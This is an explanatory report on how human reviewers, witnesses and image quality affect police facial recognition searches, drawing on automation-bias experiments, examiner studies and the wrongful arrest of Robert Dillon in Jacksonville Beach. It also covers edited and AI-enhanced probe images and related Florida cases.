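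Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs of strangers as matches when the label was "same person", 17% when it was "different people" and 19% when there was no label. The evidence for a difference between the two labels was strong, but it was weaker for a difference between "same person" and no label.

The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted to see before saying "same", but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. This is a mild form of automation bias, except that a label from another human had practically the same effect as one from a computer. Yet more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted a computer's. The effect of human labels matters for second reviews because someone who checks a match that a colleague has already approved, as the second and third reviewers did in Porcha Woodruff's case, begins with a "same person"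 label.

The bias gets stronger when part of the face is hidden. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with 150 people, using a digital mask to cover the lower half of one face in some pairs. With uncovered faces, the volunteers accepted 16% of the false pairs when these were labelled "different people" and 21% when they were labelled "same person". With masks, the figures were 13% and 33%. The volunteers were less accurate with masked faces but just as confident. A hat or hood might have a similar effect, because it also hides part of the face.

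To try to reduce the labels' influence, Barragan and colleagues then told some new volunteers that the algorithm was right 95% of the time and others that it was right 65% of the time, and repeated the figure beside each masked pair. The labels had less influence than before, and the researchers concluded that reviewers should know how often the software errs. But the benefit for an innocent person picked out by the software looks small. Volunteers given the 95% figure still accepted 32% of the false pairs labelled "same person", and those given the 65% figure accepted 29%, compared with 33% among those given no figure. The labels' influence shrank mostly because people made more mistakes on false pairs labelled "different people".

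### Random scores and random criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) simulated a police search more closely in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They took two surveillance pictures from real criminal investigations and used Google's image search to find three similar-looking people for each. They showed the pictures to 149 Americans online and presented the similar-looking people as candidates from a facial recognition program. All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

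In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate a biography: one had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard.

In the search with scores, 74% of participants picked someone. In the search with biographies, 57% did. These figures are a warning about how readily people choose from a list of innocent faces, but they don't measure the effect of the scores or the biographies, because no group saw the faces without them. The random assignment does measure it, and the two kinds of information worked differently:

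- Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as looking more like the culprit (4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the candidate with 84). But they did not pick that candidate more often. Each score got about a third of the choices.
- Of those who picked someone in the other search, 51% chose the man with similar convictions. Only 23% chose the man from the Coast Guard. Another 26% chose the man who had been in prison at the time, perhaps because they noticed the word "prison" and not the dates.

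A criminal record therefore seems more dangerous than a score, though the experiment's design leaves some doubt. The faces with scores were all White and those with biographies were all Black. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, and 69% of participants were White. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. A score may matter more in practice than it did here, because it usually determines the order of the list. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to working examiners. The examiners spent longest on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

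### Overruling a system that is usually right

In the experiments with labels, half the labels were wrong. Real software is much more accurate, so a reviewer who always agreed with it would seldom be wrong. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave participants the answers of a highly accurate system. Participants did better with its help than without it, but worse than the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted many of its errors, even when the researchers put the errors on pairs that more than 89% of people get right unaided.

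Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, added a time limit. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The participants gave an answer, saw the system's answer, then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their first answers were right 65.3% of the time, and their final answers were right 78.9% of the time.

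Neither result settles whether police should drop the reviewer. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a true match and accepting a false one, but police who reject a true match lose a lead, whereas those who accept a false one may lock up an innocent person. How people handled the system's errors is more relevant, and they handled them poorly. When the system was wrong, many people who had been right changed their minds. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 31% in relative terms after a ten-second look and by about 45% after a two-second or five-second one. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had answered "definitely".

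Time pressure might make this worse, which would matter for officers responding to live alerts. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one. They found no significant increase in the number of system errors that people accepted, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to rule out an increase.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only 10% were. Mismatches are usually common on a candidate list, since most of the faces on it are wrong. But a supervisor who signs off matches that two good examiners have already approved may be much closer to the 10% condition, and might go months without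 seeing a bad match.

Mueller and colleagues tested people on 160 pairs of face images, 10% of them mismatched, and showed them the real output of an algorithm that got every pair right. They told participants that the algorithm was more than 99.9% accurate. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached 100%. Those who saw only the word leaned further towards saying "match", and the word affected their confidence as much on close calls as on clear ones. Those who saw the scores were more cautious when the score was near the threshold.

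### Trained examiners

The volunteers in all these experiments were members of the public. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the main test of professionals on candidate lists, which the researchers ran with the Australian Passport Office. They gave staff an applicant's recent passport photograph and the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, they replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

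| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The passport officers used an average of about 60 such lists a day but did no better than people who had never seen one. Years in the job made no difference within either professional group. Results for individual staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

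The examiners did clearly better. They missed the right face as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to choose a wrong one, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests. This is the strongest result in favour of expert review, though it comes from seven people, who still got nearly a third of the lists wrong. The task was hard partly because the photographs of adults were almost ten years apart on average and many of the lists involved children.

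Professionals have done much better when comparing single pairs of faces. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) reports a test in which students had an average error rate above 30% and professional groups had one below 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs in which one face was masked, and both also did better than the control group.

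Time probably explains part of the contrast with the passport office. Howard and colleagues note that a forensic examiner may have weeks or months for a comparison, which is impossible for each face when someone is reviewing 73 candidates. A quick review could still focus on the most informative features. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* identifies foreheads and ears as especially useful for reaching the right answer, so the hat in the Woodruff probe image seems a more serious defect.

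Some police forces also use "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, who can be as accurate as examiners. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that super-recognisers decided quickly, with high confidence, and leaned towards "same person", while examiners were slow and careful and leaned neither way. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agreed with each other more and used the whole scale of certainty, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. The examiners' habits seem preferable for a check meant to stop false matches.

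Even good examiners do worse with longer lists. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* summarises an experiment in which Rebecca Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With more candidates, the examiners picked more wrong faces and found fewer right ones. The search that led to Robert Williams returned a list more than twice as long as the longest of these. The same review covers a study in which Eden Clothier and colleagues compared older and newer software. Examiners using the newer software were worse at finding the right face and at rejecting lists that did not contain it, because the wrong faces looked more like the person in the probe image.

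### FISWG's reviewers and examiners

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which publishes guidance on comparing faces, distinguishes between facial reviewers and facial examiners. Reviewers check the software's candidate lists, while examiners make detailed comparisons and need more training. White and colleagues used this distinction to sort the passport staff. Their reviewers had received a little training when they joined and checked faces as one of many tasks. Their examiners spent much of the day on detailed comparison, and some gave evidence in court.

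Detroit's directive calls the person who works through a candidate list an examiner, but FISWG defines that as a reviewer's job. So the title alone doesn't show that the person has the skills of the seven specialists in Australia.

It is also unclear how much the recommended training helps. White and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had tested whether training guidelines, including FISWG's, made people more accurate, and that some recommended methods had turned out not to. Ten years later, Stewart and Kukucka described the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. The examiners' advantage may come partly from natural ability, or from working alongside colleagues who tell them when they are wrong. Edakoth and colleagues criticise FISWG's guidelines for treating the review as if it were independent of the algorithm. The guidelines cover procedure, but not how accurate the software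 and the reviewer are together.

Many users of facial recognition have had no formal training. According to a US government report that Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### Averaging separate judgements

People and software can do better together than either does alone if they judge the faces separately and someone combines the results. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when this helps. They used ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had each judged 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale. They converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings.

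They measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The benefit of combining two judges is then:

benefit = AUC of the averaged ratings − AUC of the better judge

Combining a person's judgment with the algorithm's helped most when the two were about equally accurate. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947. Adding the judgment of someone whose AUC was no more than 0.092 lower (0.855 or better) generally improved the result, but adding that of most people below this level made it worse. A somewhat less accurate person can help because people and the algorithm make different mistakes, and when both rate how certain they are, a confident right answer can outweigh a hesitant wrong one.

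Phillips and colleagues then simulated a rule that averages the two judgements if the person's is within 0.092 of the algorithm's and otherwise uses the algorithm's alone. The average AUC rose to 0.969, which means the share of comparisons in the wrong order fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. They chose the cut-off using the same data they used to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, although a second data set also showed a benefit from combining people with the algorithm. A person could help less if the algorithm hardly ever made errors on such pairs.

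The method doesn't transfer easily to a police search, because the reviewer never judges the faces that the software left out. The results for pairs of people apply more directly. Among all 2,628 possible pairings of the 73 participants, the benefit again shrank as the gap in ability grew. A second reviewer who is much less accurate than the first can make the joint answer worse. This matters for any rule that requires a certain number of reviewers without requiring that they be tested, such as the two-person check in the EU's AI Act.

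### The witness as another check

When police put the face the software selected in a photo lineup, the witness also checks the match, but from memory. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Genesis Argueta and colleagues tested whether this check weakens as the database grows.

One experiment had 104 participants, recruited at the University of Notre Dame. Each studied a photograph of a "culprit" and then sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that did not, repeating the task until they got it right. After a minute's break, they looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Everyone did this for six culprits. All the pictures were mugshots of Black men.

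Some of the lineups included the culprit, and participants answered 55% of those correctly. In the others, the researchers replaced him with an innocent look-alike. To find one, they searched a database for the culprit's face, excluded his own pictures and took the top result. They did this with databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs, and kept the other five faces in the lineup the same.

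| Size of database | Picked the look-alike | Picked one of the other five | Correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the smaller databases, the look-alike was only slightly more likely to be picked than any other face in the lineup. With the largest, people picked him more than twice as often as the average filler, who was picked 8.5% of the time. Fillers are supposed to protect an innocent suspect by drawing most of the wrong picks, but with the largest database much of that protection was lost.

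People who picked someone were also a little more confident with the largest database (6.2 out of 10) than with the middle one (5.4). Argueta and colleagues find this worrying because police and courts often take confidence as a sign of reliability. The difference between the largest and smallest (5.8) databases was not statistically significant. When the real culprit was present, confidence averaged 7.5.

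The 20.2% represents 21 picks in 104 lineups, based on only six culprits, two of whom did not appear in the first round of the experiment. The rate barely changed between 500 and 5,000 photographs and then jumped, so one cannot extrapolate from it to the roughly 49 million photographs in the Williams search. The researchers expect a much stronger effect at that size, which seems likely because the top result would look even more like the culprit. But a real witness may have had a worse view of the culprit than these participants did, or a much longer one. The experiment also left out the examiner, who might have rejected some of the look-alikes. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because in a large database all the leading candidates resemble the culprit.

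### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The lineup results support requiring police to have other evidence against a suspect before they show a witness the suspect's photograph. Detroit accepted such a rule in its settlement, and a law with the same effect came into force in Indiana in 2026. No experiment has measured how many wrongful arrests the rule prevents. One advantage is that it does not depend on anyone getting better at comparing faces, which training seems to do little to improve.

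Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind second review, in which the second reviewer does not know what the first one decided. Howard and colleagues showed that another person's verdict shifts a reviewer's judgement, but none of these experiments tested a complete blind review of a candidate list. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on its benefit. If two reviewers each accepted 21% of false matches, and their errors were independent, only 4.4% would get past both, and the chance of accepting at least one false match in the ten-candidate example would fall from 90% to about 36%. The real improvement would be smaller, because two reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent.

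The proposals to hide similarity scores and shuffle the candidates are also untested on face searches in these studies. The fingerprint experiment supports shuffling. The case for hiding scores is weaker, since random scores did not change whom people picked, and Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores because the word "match" alone misleads people more. Hiding both the score and the verdict would be compatible with both recommendations. If the software has to show one of them, a score seems better.

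Stewart and Kukucka also suggest a compromise: the reviewer records a decision, then sees the score and may change the decision as long as the change goes on file. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study followed a very similar procedure, and many of them gave up correct answers when the system's answer was different. So the procedure would record the software's influence without preventing it. That record would still be useful to a prosecutor or defence lawyer, who could see if the reviewer had first said "different people".

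Withholding the candidates' criminal records has more direct support, because the randomly assigned records changed whom people picked. A department could easily do this by giving the examiner only the photographs. Someone else could then check the records for dates that rule a candidate out, such as those of a prison term.

White and colleagues propose testing staff on realistic candidate lists and choosing those who do well, because ability varies so much and experience does not predict it. The simulation by Phillips and colleagues supports selecting people by accuracy, but only for cases where their judgements are averaged with an algorithm's.

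Finally, Stewart and Kukucka propose planting known innocent people in the candidate list, such as people who died before the crime. At present every face on the list is a possible suspect, so the department can't tell a wrong choice from a right one. If an examiner picked a planted face, the department could count that as an error, and over enough searches it would learn how often its examiners choose the wrong person. Stewart and Kukucka took the idea from other kinds of forensic comparison and have not tested it on face searches.

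## Jacksonville Beach: an arrest that began with a poor probe image

Most of those experiments used clear, front-facing photographs. The probe image in Robert Dillon's case was much worse. His lawyers believe it was a phone photograph of a computer screen playing a restaurant's security recording. Police arrested Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later.

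Dillon sued in June 2026. Most of the details below come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so they are one side's account and not a court's findings. The lawyers make many of the claims about the image "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but may not yet have proof.

### The picture from McDonald's

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a girl under twelve told a police officer that a man in the restaurant had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. She had phoned her mother, and the man had left. The next morning another officer, David Cohill, watched the security recording and saw a white man in a black jacket with fur-like trim. Cohill attached two phone photographs to his report, but the man's face in them was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

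Police may have been able to get better pictures of the man. The restaurant's manager, Brenda Wilson, told Scott O'Connell, the officer who took over the case, that he was a regular customer, but O'Connell allegedly never looked for him in older recordings. The man had collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through the app, which normally requires a phone number, an email address or a payment method. According to Dillon's lawyers, the police never asked McDonald's for the order. The order might have given them a name without any comparison of faces.

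O'Connell searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender register and found nobody. On 27 November he sent a bulletin with pictures of the man to neighbouring forces. The lawyers believe these were Cohill's phone photographs, even though O'Connell had the recording.

### "A 93% match"

Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate force that covers the surrounding county, ran a facial recognition search on the pictures and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

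This does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. To interpret the number, O'Connell needed to know which algorithm produced it, how many candidates the search returned and how they scored. If ten other men had scored 92, the result was almost worthless. Walters allegedly told him none of this, did not mention the quality of the picture and did not warn that the result was only a lead. Nothing indicates that O'Connell asked. The lawyers also believe that no colleague checked Walters's work.

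It isn't certain which system Walters used. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, and WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) both named the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES), which belongs to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office on the other side of the state. The complaint also listed the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. In July the lawyers dropped the sheriff from the case and removed the statement that the search ran on FACES, though they still describe FACES as a system that Jacksonville can use.

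FACES is one of the longest-running police face search systems in the United States and uses algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. In 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, and at least 196 agencies had access. The images include driving licence photographs, so people who have never been arrested can appear as candidate matches. The ACLU of Florida said the system was used for more than 8,000 searches a month and alleged that Pinellas does not audit its accuracy or how other agencies use it. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 38.5 million photographs would return 38 or 39 false matches on average.

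### What the warrant application left out

O'Connell phoned Dillon on the afternoon the result arrived. Dillon remembers telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man. Dillon phoned the police in Fort Myers and in Jacksonville Beach to ask about the call. Both departments told him it sounded like a hoax, and he heard nothing more for eight months.

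On 10 January 2024, another officer showed Wilson six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. Wilson picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy on the night of the encounter and had not seen or heard all of it, but she said she knew the man from earlier visits. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

The lineup experiment at Notre Dame suggests that Wilson had good reason to pick a look-alike whom software had found in a large database. The ACLU says that witnesses chose the wrong person in this way in more than half of the fifteen known wrongful arrests. Wilson's identification was also doubtful because it depended on her recognising a regular customer, and a man who lived 300 miles away was very unlikely to be one.

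O'Connell also asked for a search of licence plate reader records. The cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. Dillon could have travelled in another car or missed the cameras, but the search didn't support the match. Local records showed no previous contact between Dillon and the Jacksonville Beach police, so they didn't support it either.

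The case file has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when O'Connell asked for an arrest warrant. A judge signed it the next day. According to Dillon's lawyers, the application omitted:

- the licence plate search
- the manager's statement that the culprit was a regular, and the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away
- the phone call, including Dillon's denial and his description of the scar
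- the poor quality of the probe image
- the department's own rule that a face search result is only a lead
- the fact that Wilson had not seen the whole encounter.

The application included the 93% score but described the lineup as "sequential", without mentioning that Wilson had also seen all six pictures together. It also noted that Wilson had picked the same man as the software, which made one resemblance look like two pieces of evidence.

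A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. When Dillon's wife said he had never been up there, the deputy answered that it was not their investigation. Dillon spent the night in custody, and borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month. The lawyers count 69 days from the arrest to the end of the case on 24 October, but the dates they give are 59 days apart. In December, Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal.

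### Who should have judged the image

Each agency has publicly placed responsibility elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police said that prosecutors alone decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered a face search hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas sheriff's office said that results are "never 'matches'", that it had proper safeguards and that only the officer who made the decision to arrest is liable, according to Good Morning America's *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition*.

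Waters and the Pinellas office are right that a search result cannot justify an arrest. But O'Connell did not rely on the result alone, because he also had a lineup, and neither statement deals with the picture. Nor could the prosecutors have judged its quality from an application that didn't mention it. On the lawyers' account, none of the three agencies had a rule that would have stopped the search:

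| Agency | Its part | Rule on image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach police | Photographed the screen and sent out the pictures | None |
| Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Ran the search and reported the score | No written minimum for searches on behalf of other forces |
| Pinellas County Sheriff's Office | Runs FACES, the system named in the first complaint | Training materials warn about poor images, but set no minimum and leave the decision to the user |

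The Jacksonville Beach force was best placed to improve the picture, because it could have exported a frame from the recording. But it was not running the search, and its policy did not require anyone to consider image quality. Walters could see that the picture was poor and could have asked for a better one. Pinellas presumably knew the most about what its software needs, but other agencies run their own searches on its system, so its staff may never have seen the picture.

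Jacksonville Beach's policy, General Order 401.14, has been in force since April 2022. It calls results "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", but it doesn't define that term, so O'Connell could have thought a lineup was enough. The order doesn't require a supervisor's approval, other evidence before a lineup or a warrant application, or any disclosure to the judge about the limits of face searches. It also doesn't require officers to ask how many candidates a search returned. Detroit's settlement, which took effect a month before O'Connell applied for the warrant, covered nearly all of these points.

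The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had an earlier warning in the case of Willie Allen Lynch. In 2015 its staff searched FACES with a poor photograph of a man selling $50 worth of crack cocaine, and an analyst sent detectives Lynch's picture and criminal record. The software had given the match a low score. The analyst later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that they never received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch said the match was wrong, but the courts let his conviction stand, so misidentification has not been established. The case does show that the office was already giving detectives one name without the rest of the candidate list.

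### How defects in an image affect the match

Face search software can only use information that reaches the picture. Each defect removes or distorts some of it:

- Low resolution. Engineers measure this by the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US standards body, says that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128. An adult's eyes are about 63 mm apart, so at 64 pixels each pixel covers about 1 mm of the face. At 16 pixels, each covers about 4 mm, and a thin scar like Dillon's could disappear.
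- Angle. Turning the head hides one side of the face and squeezes the rest. At 45 degrees, eyes that would be 64 pixels apart from the front are only about 45 apart. A camera near the ceiling also makes the forehead look larger and the jaw smaller. The best recent algorithms cope well with this.
- Lighting. A shadow can hide an eye socket or produce an edge that looks like part of the face. In an overexposed area every pixel has the maximum value, so darkening the picture later cannot bring back the skin texture.
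- Blur. Movement or poor focus mixes the light from neighbouring points. Wrinkles and the edges of the eyelids go first, so different faces start to look alike.
- Compression. Security systems save storage space by discarding fine detail and describing the picture in small blocks. A face with 16 pixels between the eyes may be only four or five blocks wide if each block is 8 pixels across, and heavy compression can turn a cheek into a couple of flat squares.
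- Covering. A hat, mask or hand removes features completely, and the software may treat the object as part of the face. People are also more easily swayed by the software's answer when half the face is hidden, as Barragan and colleagues found.

Photographing a screen degrades the image further. The screen may reflect light, the colours shift, and the pixels of the screen and camera can interact to produce false stripes. Police can avoid these problems by copying the video file.

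Some of these defects mainly make the search miss the culprit. If a blurred image produces a template far from that of the culprit's licence photograph, the culprit's score falls. In a search with a threshold, the culprit then drops off the list. The police may get no candidates, which loses them a lead but puts no innocent person under suspicion.

Other defects raise the scores of the wrong people. If little is visible except a beard, a pale face and a heavy shadow, the software may give many bearded men high scores. Two poor pictures of different people may also score highly because they share the same blur or sunglasses. In a database of 38.5 million photographs, a picture that raised the false match rate from one in a million to one in 100,000 would increase the expected number of wrong candidates from about 39 to 385.

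The evidence on how common this second effect is is mixed. Patrick Grother of NIST warns that images outside the software's normal range cause more false matches as well as more misses. But in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Maria Cuellar and colleagues (2025) degraded computer-generated faces in controlled ways and found that misses rose as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution, while false matches were most common near the original quality. Both kinds of error were more frequent for women and Black people. Real surveillance pictures combine several defects, so the experiment can't rule out Grother's concern, but it suggests that a bad picture mostly makes the software miss people.

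That would still be dangerous with a list of fixed length, because a stranger takes the culprit's place. The examiner's job is also harder, because the picture lacks the details that would rule out the stranger. For example, if the phone photograph was too coarse to show a scar like Dillon's, the absence of a scar could not clear him, and someone needed to look for it in the original recording.

### Automated quality scores

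Software can measure many of these defects before a search. The international standard for this is ISO/IEC 29794-5, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security implements in a free program called Open Source Facial Image Quality (OFIQ).

OFIQ scores a face image from 0 to 100 on separate measures such as sharpness, exposure, compression, head angle, the distance between the eyes and whether anything covers the face. It also gives a unified score, which predicts how useful the image will be for face recognition. This score comes from a neural network that turns a face into a list of numbers, called a template. Researchers trained the network so that the template, treated as a vector, is longer for faces that are easier to recognise.

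The separate scores are probably more helpful to police than the unified one. An officer can respond to a low sharpness score by looking for a clearer frame, or to a low head-angle score by looking for one where the man faces the camera. With a whole recording available, as in Dillon's case, a program could score every frame and choose the best.

But a quality score describes only the picture, not who is in the database, so an excellent picture of a culprit who isn't there will still match strangers. The standard also suits passport and border photographs better than images from shop cameras. Some of its measures, such as an even background and a closed mouth, matter little to an investigator, and a border officer can take another picture if the first is poor. A police force would have to test its own software on its own kind of images to find the score at which results become unreliable.

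Neither Detroit's directive nor the Florida policies set a minimum image-quality score or a minimum number of pixels. OSAC's range of 64 to 128 pixels is only guidance, and the lower figure applies only in ideal conditions. Police can reasonably object to a strict cut-off, because a poor picture may be the only lead in a murder case. They could instead allow the search, but record the score and require stronger evidence before an arrest. In Jacksonville Beach, the report would then at least have shown a low quality score next to the 93%.

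### Edited faces, a film star and sketches

Some police have tried to improve or replace a bad picture. The best-known examples come from Clare Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a study from the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law.

In 2017 New York police were looking for a man who had apparently stolen beer from a pharmacy. The security picture was pixelated and partly obscured, and the search produced nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the unit searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and picked a candidate from the results. Officers then made an arrest. In another case the unit used a picture of a New York Knicks basketball player.

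Searching with a photo of Harrelson relies on two judgements about resemblance instead of one. A detective thinks the thief looks like Harrelson, and the software finds that a man in the database looks like Harrelson too. But the thief might resemble Harrelson around the eyes and the candidate around the jaw, so the two men may look nothing like each other. A high score would show only that the candidate strongly resembles Harrelson.

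Garvie also found that the New York unit edited faces. Staff replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet and an open mouth with the closed lips of a model. They mirrored one half of a face to fill in the other, and used a drawing tool to create a missing cheek and chin. These edits were understandable because the software of the time worked best with neutral, frontal faces. But a template made from such a picture partly describes the model or no real person, and the score doesn't show which parts came from the culprit.

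At least half a dozen American police departments allowed searches with an artist's sketch, but such searches work badly. In one test that Garvie cites, the right person appeared among the top 200 candidates in only about one search in twenty. Everyone else on the lists was an innocent person who resembled a drawing made from a witness's memory.

Some rules have since addressed manually produced and edited images. Washington state bans face searches with "a sketch or other manually produced image". It also forbids agencies to manipulate a picture substantially in ways that don't fit the software's intended use and training. The second rule gives vendors a lot of discretion, because a company that builds an editing tool into its product can say that editing is part of the intended use. Detroit instead requires the examiner's report to show the picture before and after any editing. The Facial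 Identification Scientific Working Group has a standard for processing images before a search, but police do not have to follow it. Jacksonville Beach's order did not cover image quality or editing.

### Why sharpening software invents detail

AI tools now make this kind of editing much easier, and the result looks like an ordinary photograph. But a small picture does not contain enough information to determine what a larger version would show.

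Suppose a camera records a patch of skin as a single grey pixel with a brightness of 100. In a sharper picture, that patch might have been four pixels, each with a brightness of 100. It might also have been two pixels of 50 and two of 150, which average 100 too but could be the edge of a scar. The small picture doesn't show which is right, so any detail a program adds when enlarging it is a guess.

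Older programs estimate missing detail by blending neighbouring pixels, which leaves the face looking soft. AI programs add detail typical of similar patches in their training pictures. This usually produces a convincing face, but the added detail comes from pictures of other people.

*PULSE* (2020), by Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University, describes a program that could turn a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, or 4,096 new pixels for every original one. The program searched through artificial faces for one that would look like the original when shrunk. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man. That result met the program's criterion, because the new face roughly matched the pixelated picture when shrunk. Menon and colleagues warned that the program's faces were imaginary and could not help identify anyone.

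Cropping a picture or brightening it evenly adds no new features, but ordinary sharpening can exaggerate the edges of compression blocks. Combining several frames of the same video can reveal real detail because each frame records slightly different information.

An invented face is an especially risky probe image because it hides the signs that the original was poor. It is sharp, well lit and facing forward, so a program like OFIQ would probably rate it highly. The facial recognition software could then find a strong match for a person who does not exist. An examiner who saw only the enhanced version would find the same eyes and mouth in both pictures and approve the match.

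Police have already begun to use such images, though most known examples did not involve face searches. *WIRED* reported in 2024 that a California detective had asked for a face search in 2020 using a picture that Parabon NanoLabs had predicted from a murder suspect's DNA. In September 2025 a sheriff's office in Utah shared an AI-enhanced version of an FBI picture of the man wanted for shooting the activist Charlie Kirk, and later noted that AI had altered it. Dillon's complaint describes fifteen wrongful arrests, and none of the accounts mentions an AI-enhanced probe image. But an investigator might not know that someone had sharpened the picture, and a defendant would be even less likely to find out.

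Courts can exclude such a picture when it is offered as evidence. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington state refused to let a murder defendant show the jury an AI-enhanced phone video, partly because forensic video experts had not accepted the method. But a court may never examine a probe image, because police can present the search as only a lead and leave the image out of the trial.

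### Other arrests by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office

The sheriff's office, which only ran the search in Dillon's case, also made the case for arresting Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and later learned that it was stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card, according to Atlanta Black Star. The ACLU alleges that the office ran a face search, described the result as an "85% match" to Richardson and then did only one more thing, which was to show the buyer a photo lineup. Richardson had been at work, 400 miles away. After his arrest in March 2026 he spent about a month in jail in Charlotte and 50 days in Jacksonville, and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors cited the facial recognition match before dropping the case in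 May, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). If the police searched with the photograph on the fake card, they may have had a much clearer image than the one from McDonald's, and in that case a better image was not enough to protect him.

The Florida Trib, a news site, uncovered another case in September. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the arrest of a 38-year-old assistant supermarket manager whom she calls Nick. Deputies handcuffed him at work in front of customers and accused him of using the internet to try to entice a 13-year-old girl into sex. He denied it and was innocent. The case cost him $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his young daughter. A police report about him survived even though a judge had ordered the case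 expunged.

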